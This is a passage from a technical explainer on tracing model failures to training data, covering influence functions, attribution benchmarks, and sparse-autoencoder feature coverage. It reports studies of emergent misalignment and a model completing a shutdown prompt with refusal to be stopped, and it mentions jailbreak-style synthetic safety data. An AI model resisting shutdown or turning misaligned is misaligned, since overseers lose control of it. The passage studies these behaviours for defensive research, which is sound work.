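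Later work makes both a pass and a failure harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Almost any method will highlight a single object on an empty background, which may partly explain why guided backpropagation's maps had looked unchanged. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomized, but suggested that the randomized network may just have noisier gradients. A method could then pass because its maps became noisier, whether or not the original maps were accurate.

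Researchers still use the weight test on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for an image model designed to be interpretable. A developer can reject a map that fails the test on the task at hand. If the map passes, the developer can check the snow hypothesis more directly by replacing the snow behind a wolf with grass and seeing whether the classifier still labels the image "wolf".

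## The case for tracing failures to training examples

Replacing the snow in a photograph with grass can show that a classifier relies on snow, but not which training photographs made it do so. Training data attribution is meant to find those photographs. Apart from the training recipe and the random starting point, everything a model has learned comes from its training examples. Supporters of attribution therefore argue that an error should be traced back to the examples that produced it. A developer who finds those examples can check whether they are mislabelled, share a shortcut such as snow, or are too few.

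Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tried this on a gap they had created. They used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children in the training set, three of them readmitted. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, and it misclassified many children in the test set.

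The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and scored every training patient's influence on the error. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The one who had not been readmitted had pushed the prediction towards the right answer, and the other three had pushed it away.

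A developer who saw these scores would quickly suspect that the training set had too few children. But attribution covers only examples in the training set, so the 20 deleted children had no scores, and the developer has to infer the gap from the examples that remain.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang's scores came from influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new optimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient of this sum is zero there:

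$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new optimum is only a short distance $\Delta$ from the old one. The first term is then approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Because $\hat\theta$ was an optimum, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. In the second term we can use the gradient at the old optimum, since the correction is proportional to $\epsilon\Delta$ and therefore negligible. This leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, or

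$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the resulting movement by the gradient of the loss on a failing input $q$ gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

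A positive value means that the loss on $q$ would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helping.

The term on the right, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the training example's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model already fits confidently and large for one that is mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual.

The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, removing one example changes little because many others hold the parameters in place. Removing an example has a larger effect where the curvature is low. Rare kinds of examples often pull in these low-curvature directions, which is probably part of the reason the four children scored so highly.

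The gradient on the left, $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$, converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on $q$. A training photograph may move the parameters a long way and still get a score of zero if it moves them in a direction that doesn't change the loss on $q$.

Without the inverse Hessian, the formula reduces to the product of two gradients that Barez and colleagues use for a single training step. Koh and Liang tested this simplification on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of those images turned out to be harmful under the full formula.

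The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing a training example would lower the model's confidence in the answer it gave. If that answer was wrong, the examples with positive scores supported the mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose we estimate the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the squared loss $L(z,\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The estimate is $\hat\theta=4$ and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the estimate by $-6/4=-1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is $-2$.

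We predict the effect of removing several examples by adding up their separate effects. The gradient for the number 3 is $4-3=1$, which gives a shift of $+0.25$.

| Numbers removed | Predicted shift | True shift | True ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | 4/3 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 | 2 |

The size of the error follows a simple rule. For a set $S$ of $k$ numbers, the predicted shift is $\frac1n\sum_{z\in S}(\hat\theta-z)$. The true new mean is $(n\hat\theta-\sum_{z\in S}z)/(n-k)$, and subtracting $\hat\theta$ from it gives

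$$\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{z\in S}(\hat\theta-z).$$

The true shift is therefore the estimated shift times $n/(n-k)$. The two differ because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset of $n$ numbers, even though $k$ of them have been removed.

This factor is 1.0001 for one photograph out of 10,000, but for a rare group the relevant $n$ can be much smaller than the size of the dataset. Suppose one of the fox-and-dog classifier's parameters is the mean brightness of the 500 night photographs, so $n=500$. Removing 400 of these photographs, only 4% of the training set, would shift the parameter five times as far as predicted.

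Adding examples produces the opposite error. In this simple case, influence scores greatly overstate the effect on the model of adding many examples of a rare kind. If the developer adds 2,000 night photographs to the 500, the true shift is $500/2{,}500$, or one fifth, of the predicted one.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached an optimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Developers usually stop training a network before that point. More training would then move the parameters even if the data stayed the same, so the formula no longer isolates the effect of removing $z$.

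The derivation also requires an invertible Hessian. In a large network, some combinations of weights can change together without affecting the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Curvature can also be negative, and then the formula predicts movement in the wrong direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined for typical modern networks for these reasons.

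The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this replacement on language models.

The repair also changes what the scores estimate. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) builds on a result from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), which showed that the damped scores approximate the solution to a different problem. For a group of training examples $S$ with extra weight $\epsilon$, the problem is to minimise

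$$\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N}D\big(h_\theta(x_v),h_{\theta_0}(x_v)\big)+\epsilon\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the trained model and $h_\theta(x_v)$ is the output for training input $x_v$. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs, where $D$ measures the distance between the old and new outputs. The middle term raises or lowers the importance of the chosen group, and the last term penalises changes to the model's parameters. The solution describes how the current model would adjust if it had to stay close to its present behaviour. This can differ from the result of retraining from scratch.

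### Approximations and alternatives

Even a valid Hessian is too large to use directly. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The main attribution methods differ in how they avoid this calculation.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) explains that TracIn scores a training example by the product of the two gradients, usually summed over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the gradients, so an example can't score highly just because its own loss is large.

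**K-FAC and EK-FAC** approximate the curvature to save memory and computation. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and writes each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing two million numbers instead of a trillion. EK-FAC keeps the main axes that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which makes the approximation more accurate.

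TRAK treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output, which makes the influence formula much easier to compute. It shortens the gradients by random projection and averages the results over several trained models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reduced the gradients of a small image network to 20,480 numbers and used models they trained on random halves of the data.

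**Datamodels** are based on actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on the failing input, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. An example's coefficient is its average effect across these subsets. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that datamodels and TRAK go beyond the leave-one-out effect because they estimate what happens when an example is removed along with many others. The drawback of datamodels is that they require a large number of training runs.

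**Unrolling** follows the training run itself. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, one step of simple gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_i w_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

The final loss on the failing input therefore depends on every weight $w_i$, and applying the chain rule backwards through the training steps gives its derivative with respect to each one. This doesn't require training to have reached an optimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. SOURCE approximates it by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Both need intermediate states from training, so a developer who downloads a finished model can apply them only to further training they do themselves.

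Even an exact derivative describes only a very small change in weight, so using it to predict the effect of a complete removal would produce the same error as in the example with the four numbers.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually compare these methods by the linear datamodeling score, which tests their predictions against retrained models. They draw subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each, and retrain on every subset, ideally several times. $F_q(S_j)$ is the average output on input $q$ after training on subset $S_j$. The attribution method's prediction for that subset is the sum of its scores $\tau_i(q)$ over the examples in it. In the form that *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives, the score is

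$$\mathrm{LDS}_q=\rho\Big(\big(F_q(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\Big)_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers then average over many inputs. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means that the predicted ranking is no better than chance.

The score measures only how well the predicted ranking matches the true one. For subsets of two numbers from 1, 2, 3 and 10, every true shift is exactly twice the prediction, but the score is still a perfect 1 because the rankings agree. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the method can predict how large an improvement will be.

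*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, after further training on Wikipedia text, using 50 test inputs and 400 retrained models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and averaged results over four collections of instructions and conversations.

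| Study and model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues, GPT-2 | MAGIC | 0.98 |
| | SOURCE | 0.39 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| | TrackStar (influence with compressed gradients) | 0.18 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | AirRep (trained text encoder) | 0.26 |
| | LoGra (influence with compressed gradients) | 0.18 |
| | LESS (gradients adjusted for the optimiser) | 0.16 |
| | TracIn | 0.11 |

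MAGIC predicts the ranking almost perfectly, which is strong evidence that the effects of data on a fine-tuned model can be computed. It also needs a lot of computation, because it works back through the training run for each question. Methods that need less computation are much less accurate. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks.

Sun and colleagues' AirRep learns to predict influence from text. They fine-tuned the language model on 10,000 small subsets of data, then trained a text encoder to rank those subsets by how much they helped on given inputs. AirRep did better on average across the four evaluation collections than every gradient method they tested, and once trained, it needed much less computation per example.

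Averaging attributions over several models improves the scores. Vary and colleagues reached 0.464 with EK-FAC on a similar GPT-2 task by averaging over ten models, although other differences in setup may account for some of the gain over 0.26. Random differences between retraining runs also affect the scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that agreement with such noisy targets doesn't guarantee that a method will retrieve the right documents.

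Adding up scores for individual examples can also miss examples that matter only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels* describes a case with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. For example, groups 1 and 2 could hold foxes at night, and groups 3 and 4 dogs at night. All four groups play the same role, so they get equal scores, and the sum is the same for groups 1 and 2 as for groups 1 and 3. But a model trained on groups 1 and 2 has no examples of dogs at night, so the sum would hide the kind of gap the developer is looking for.

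### From one error to a class of failures

Developers seldom care about a single photograph, so Ley and colleagues extend attribution to any differentiable property of the model, such as its average loss on a slice of data. They also score groups of similar training examples instead of individual ones, partly because removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change anything measurable. Computing one gradient per group instead of one per example made the computation 10 to 50 times faster in some settings.

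Quirke and colleagues traced a model's performance on a whole benchmark to its training data. They took a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, trained it further on 130 million tokens that included such material, and used MAGIC to identify which tokens had improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062. As a control, retraining after an equally large but random change to the data raised the loss by 0.003.

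Both approaches assume that the developer already knows which failures belong together. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfEmbed, which uses attribution to find the groups. Its premise is that two errors have the same cause if the same training examples influenced them in the same way.

With 10,000 training photographs, each error has a list of 10,000 influence scores, which is too long to cluster well. InfEmbed compresses it by approximating the inverse Hessian as $M\lambda^{-1}M^\top$, where $M$ has only a few columns, typically 100. Each photograph $z$ then gets a short embedding

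$$\mu(z)=\lambda^{-1/2}M^\top\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

and the influence of one example on another is the product of their embeddings. Wang and colleagues proved that examples with similar embeddings must also have similar lists of influences. InfEmbed groups the embeddings with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

If we use only the final layer and ignore the curvature, the similarity of two photographs is

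$$(y-p)^\top(y'-p')\;x^\top x',$$

where $x$ is the penultimate activations, $y$ the true label written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Take a night fox to which the classifier gives a 20% chance of being a fox. Its error vector $y-p$ is $(0.8,-0.8)$. A second night fox with a 30% chance has the vector $(0.7,-0.7)$, and the product of the two is 1.12. For a dog that the classifier calls a fox with 80% confidence, the product with the first fox is $-1.28$. For a fox that it recognises with 95% confidence, the product is only 0.08. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate opposite errors and correct answers without needing a setting like Domino's $\gamma$.

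Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 altered models that Eyuboglu and colleagues had used for Domino. The table gives precision-at-10 for InfEmbed, with Domino's in brackets.

| Data | Rare subclass | Shortcut | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.67 (0.60) |
| Medical images | 0.57 (0.39) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.73 (0.58) |
| Medical time series | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.81 (0.90) |

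On images, the largest gains were for rare subclasses, the case closest to underrepresentation in the training data. Earlier results had suggested that a classifier's activations separate rare inputs poorly. InfEmbed also uses only the classifier, so the classifier's gradients may contain information about rare inputs that clustering its activations misses. On synthetic images with known weak groups, InfEmbed found 91% of the groups and PlaneSpot found 85%, but InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, at 15% against 7%.

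For each slice, InfEmbed can list the training examples that most harm the model's performance on it, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. They applied this to an ordinary image classifier and found a slice, with 36% accuracy, that mixed vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents were pictures of other objects with something like a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A method that groups pictures by subject would probably not put these errors together. In a news dataset, a slice of 139 articles had 3% accuracy, mostly because the classifier filed articles labelled "science and technology" under "business". Many were about technology companies' profits and products, so the labels may have been wrong.

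Wang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in X-rays of children's hands by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one of five age groups. They left the test images unchanged. In each version, the worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents carried the planted mark. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every training image from the age group carried the mark, so the opponents' high scores could have come from their class rather than the shortcut. More generally, the developer still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the harm, and the held-out data must contain the failure.

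### Attribution to a concept

Averaging over many inputs reduces the effect of incidental details, but another option is to remove them from the target. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models, where a harmful answer contains many words unrelated to the harm. Ordinary influence functions estimate which data made those exact words likely, and often return documents that merely share vocabulary with the answer.

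Concept Influence starts from a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents the behaviour. The direction can come from a probe, a small linear model that detects a concept in the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder feature. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activations at layer $\ell$, the concept's strength is $f_v(x)=v^\top a_\ell(x)$. The method puts the gradient of this strength in place of the gradient of the loss:

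$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{test})^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

In the camera example, the developer could use a "fence post" direction to look for the photographs that led the classifier to represent the post. This would not show whether the classifier relies on the post.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as incorrect medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. They built four datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scored every example. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits.

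A small part of the data was responsible for much of the behaviour. Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high.

In one case, the choice of attribution target greatly changed which training data appeared influential. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, along with remarks about identity checks and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by the sparse autoencoder features it activated. The top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking when they used ordinary influence functions, but historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime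 when they used Concept Influence. The Concept Influence features came mainly from the harmful half of the data.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster versions of Concept Influence by leaving out the Hessian and then most of the gradient calculation. The first, projection difference, measures how much more strongly the concept appears in a training answer than in the model's own answer to the same prompt. The second, the vector filter, measures only how strongly it appears in the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. The faster versions did well when the harmful data resembled the test prompts. They did worse on incorrect solutions to maths problems, which made models "evil" even though the solutions themselves didn't look evil. The vector filter sometimes failed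 completely on this data.

On real data, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant, a public, human-written dataset, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. Both scores generally rose with the amount of data, so some of the improvement in safety may have come from using less data.

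### Attribution from activation shifts

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid parameter gradients in the attribution itself. They divide the training data into overlapping subsets and learn a small adjustment for each one, called a steering operator, which imitates the effect of training on that subset. If $h_x$ is the activations for input $x$ and $o_x$ the model's original output scores, the scores after applying the operator for subset $k$ are

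$$\tilde o_k(x)=o_x+B(h_x)\,a_k .$$

All the operators share the network $B$, and each has its own small matrix $a_k$. The training objective has one term that rewards an operator for improving predictions on its own subset, a second that penalises it for changing predictions on other examples, and a third that encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

For a new input, STRIDE applies each operator in turn and records how much the loss changes. If $y_k$ is the change for subset $k$, and $M_{ki}$ is 1 when example $i$ belongs to that subset and 0 otherwise, the scores $w$ are the solution to

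$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The last term favours solutions in which most examples score zero. As in a group test, if three subsets all affect the loss and only one document belongs to all three, that document is probably responsible. When an output depends on only a few examples, a small number of subsets is enough to find them. Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples.

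STRIDE was tested on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters trained from scratch, a harder setting for attribution than fine-tuning. Its linear datamodeling scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra, the best gradient method. AirRep scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, against an estimated 52 for LoGra and 116 for AirRep. After fine-tuning, STRIDE beat AirRep on two datasets and lost to it on two.

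STRIDE leads, but its scores are low, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. STRIDE's operators learn from the original model's outputs, not from retrained models, so it is an assumption that they reflect the effects of retraining, and these scores only partly support it.

Simple word matching selected training data almost as well as STRIDE and LoGra in a test by Dagli and colleagues. They chose 1,000 examples for each of 66 language tasks and fine-tuned a model on them. The average score was 49.5 with word matching, 49.7 with STRIDE, 49.9 with LoGra and 43.0 with random selection.

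STRIDE's explanations of individual outputs need the same caution. Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented language model, the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued with a refusal to be silenced or stopped. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown as the most influential training document. That document may have shaped the answer, or it may have ranked first only because its wording overlaps with the prompt's.

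## The case for looking for features the training data lacks

Attribution can't score examples that a training set lacks, such as the records of the 20 children that Koh and Liang deleted. Feature coverage is an attempt to measure what is missing. The developer takes a list of features that a model can represent, runs a dataset through the model, and notes which features never become active. If a language model has a feature for questions about burglary and nothing in its safety training data activates it, the data probably contain no such questions. The developer doesn't have to see the model fail first. The result is easier to act on than a list of influential examples, because the developer can use the description of a missing feature as an instruction for writing new examples.

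### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

The list of features usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. A layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a few thousand numbers, but the model seems to keep track of many more concepts than that. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual explanation, which is that each concept has its own direction in the layer and only a few concepts are active at once. The autoencoder therefore approximates the activations $x$ by a weighted sum of directions $d_j$:

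$$x \approx \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The autoencoder's encoder computes the weights $z_j$, most of which are zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations as $\hat x$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total weight on features. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$. A solution with three active features, a total weight of 2 and a squared error of 0.5 has a loss of $0.5+0.2=0.7$. Forty features with a total weight of 6 might reduce the error to 0.3, but the loss would be $0.3+0.6=0.9$, so training favours the three features. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Neither version rewards a feature for having a meaning people would recognise.

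### FAC Synthesis

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these features to find and fill gaps with a method called feature activation coverage (FAC) Synthesis. For one task, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, to detect toxic queries. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the model's middle layer.

The developer starts by choosing an anchor corpus, a collection of text that represents the task. For toxicity, Li and colleagues used 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations that includes deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers.

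A language model then marks the features that matter for the task. It reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, summarises what they have in common and rates how relevant that is to the task. One feature was most active on questions about whom it would be easiest to rob, and the model marked it as relevant. It marked another, which was active on the word "According", as irrelevant. Two people checked a sample of the features marked as relevant, and both agreed that 84% to 86% of them were relevant, depending on the task.

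Next, the developer compares the anchor corpus with the seed data, the examples already in hand. A text activates a feature if the feature's weight exceeds a threshold $\delta$ anywhere in the text. If $F_{anchor}$ and $F_{seed}$ are the task-relevant features that at least one text in each dataset activates, the missing features are the set difference

$$F_{miss} = F_{anchor} \setminus F_{seed}.$$

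Li and colleagues found 214 missing features for toxicity detection and 2,004 for instruction following.

A generator, which is another language model or the same one, then writes examples for each missing feature. It first produces a few candidates from the feature's description. The candidates that activate the feature most and least form a contrastive pair, which the generator uses to write the final examples. The developer keeps only those that activate the feature above the threshold. For toxicity, examples from this procedure activated 81.8% of the missing features, compared with 69.6% without contrastive pairs.

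The coverage of a dataset $S$ is

$$\mathrm{FAC}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{|F_{anchor}|},$$

where $F_S$ is the set of task-relevant features that $S$ activates. Suppose that ten features are relevant to toxicity:

| Features | Anchor corpus | Seed data | Seed data plus new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, threats, fraud, weapons | Active | Active | Active |
| Burglary, drug sales, exam cheating | Active | Inactive | Active |
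| Self-harm | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Stalking, forgery | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Coverage | | 4/8 = 50% | 7/8 = 87.5% |

The seed data have four missing features, and the generator succeeds with three of them. The seed data also lack stalking and forgery, but these don't count as missing because the anchor corpus has no examples of either. The formula can also overstate coverage. If the seed data activated forgery, the formula would give 5/8, even though the seed data would still lack half of the anchor corpus's features. Counting only the features that both datasets activate avoids this problem.

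Li and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the error of a model trained on synthetic data. Part of the bound grows with the distance between the real task and the synthetic data, which is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(D_{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)+\varepsilon\big)}.$$

Here $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are the distributions of feature activations in the task and in the synthetic data, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for differences between texts that activate the same features. If a feature occurs in the task but never in the synthetic data, the divergence $D_{KL}$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Adding one example of each missing feature can make the divergence finite, but the divergence may still be large. The argument therefore supports coverage only as a minimum requirement for good data.

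### Evidence from toxicity detection and instruction following

Li and colleagues tested the toxicity detectors on 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of which were toxic. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. A detector that ranked the queries at random would score about 7%.

| Training data | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 |
| Full human-written dataset | 49.6 |
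| Synthetic, to cover clusters of ordinary activations | 45.6 |
| Synthetic, for randomly chosen autoencoder features | 50.6 |
| Synthetic, from SynAlign, the best rival method | 58.8 |
| Synthetic, for missing task-relevant features | 62.6 |

The random features are a useful control because they come from the same autoencoder. But many of them are irrelevant, like the one for "According", so the 12-point advantage over them could come from choosing relevant features as well as from choosing missing ones. A comparison with relevant features that the seed data already covered would have separated the two effects.

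Coverage also predicted which synthetic datasets would produce good detectors, correlating with the detector's score at $r=0.95$. On the other tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Common measures of variety were much worse predictors, and the share of distinct words correlated negatively with the toxicity score. However, these datasets came from different generation methods and differed in more than coverage. A dataset with more toxic queries will usually activate more toxicity features, so coverage may partly measure how much of the data is about the task.

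For instruction following, Li and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 synthetic examples and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own answers. The model won 21.3% of the comparisons, about the same as a model trained on MAGPIE, a synthetic dataset of 300,000 examples. Li and colleagues took that model's score from the MAGPIE paper, so differences in training may have affected the comparison. In a fairer test, they trained a model on 2,000 examples generated with MAGPIE's method, and it won only 6.7%.

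The method did little for mathematics and programming, where scores rose by at most 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that such reasoning depends on several layers of the model, while their features come from one. Sparse autoencoder features can still help with mathematics data. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them to select, order and group problems for reinforcement learning, and raised one model's average accuracy by 3.1%. That method reorganises existing data and doesn't look for missing features.

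### Covering more features with the same number of examples

Covering more features normally requires more examples, so an improvement could come from the extra data alone. Li and colleagues therefore generated data for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing toxicity features, once with one example per feature and once with 200 examples in total. With the total fixed, the 30% dataset has about three examples for each of 64 features, and the 100% dataset has about one for each of 214.

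The detectors improved as coverage rose in both versions. Scores went from a baseline of 39.0% to 45.6% with 30% of the missing features, 46.6% with 60% and 49.1% with all of them, so 30% of the features produced about two thirds of the total gain. These scores are lower than those in the table above because these detectors had only their final layer trained.

The amount of data can't explain the results of the version with a fixed total, but differences in variety might. Three examples written from one description probably resemble each other, so the 30% dataset is likely to be more repetitive as well as less complete. A control with 200 equally varied examples of features the seed data already covered would show how much variety alone contributes. The scores are also averages over all the test queries, so we can't tell whether new examples about burglary corrected the detector's errors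 on burglary.

### Qwen-Scope

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applied a similar method to safety training for Qwen3-8B, using an autoencoder on the model's 30th layer. A judge model rated each feature's relevance to safety. For the relevant features, GPT-4 wrote both direct requests and disguised versions that imitate jailbreak attempts. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers, which were refusals for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The Qwen Team kept a request only if it activated its target feature.

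The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features. The same amount of data sampled from an existing safety dataset, or generated as safety-related requests without target features, left substantial gaps. The high coverage is unsurprising because the method discards every example that misses its target, but it does show that a generator can produce text for almost any feature on the list.

The effect on the trained model is more informative, because the Qwen Team compared safety datasets of equal size. Accuracy in the table is 100 minus the average of the two error rates.

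| Safety training data | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

The feature-driven data brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on 15 times as many safety examples. It outperformed random synthetic data only because the model refused fewer harmless requests, while attacks succeeded slightly more often. The Qwen Team had wanted to reach rare unsafe requests that ordinary safety data miss, but these results show no improvement in refusing harmful requests. *Qwen-Scope* calls coverage "intentionally coarse" and says it does not guarantee better behaviour.

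### The anchor corpus defines what is missing

Measuring what a dataset lacks requires a standard for what it should contain. FAC Synthesis uses the anchor corpus as that standard, so it cannot detect gaps that the anchor corpus shares with the seed data, such as stalking and forgery in the example. An anchor corpus of English reviews would not have revealed that the sentiment classifier in the Spotlight study was trained without Spanish reviews.

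*Qwen-Scope* defines coverage without a separate anchor corpus. If $T$ is the set of all features that the judge model rates as relevant, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some example in } D \text{ activates } i\big].$$

This definition can count a feature as missing even if no safety dataset contains it. The result still depends on what the judge considers relevant and on the text used to train the autoencoder, but that text can be much broader than any collection made for one task. A developer who still uses an anchor corpus can reduce the problem by drawing it from the inputs the model will receive in use.

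### Features that the model never learned

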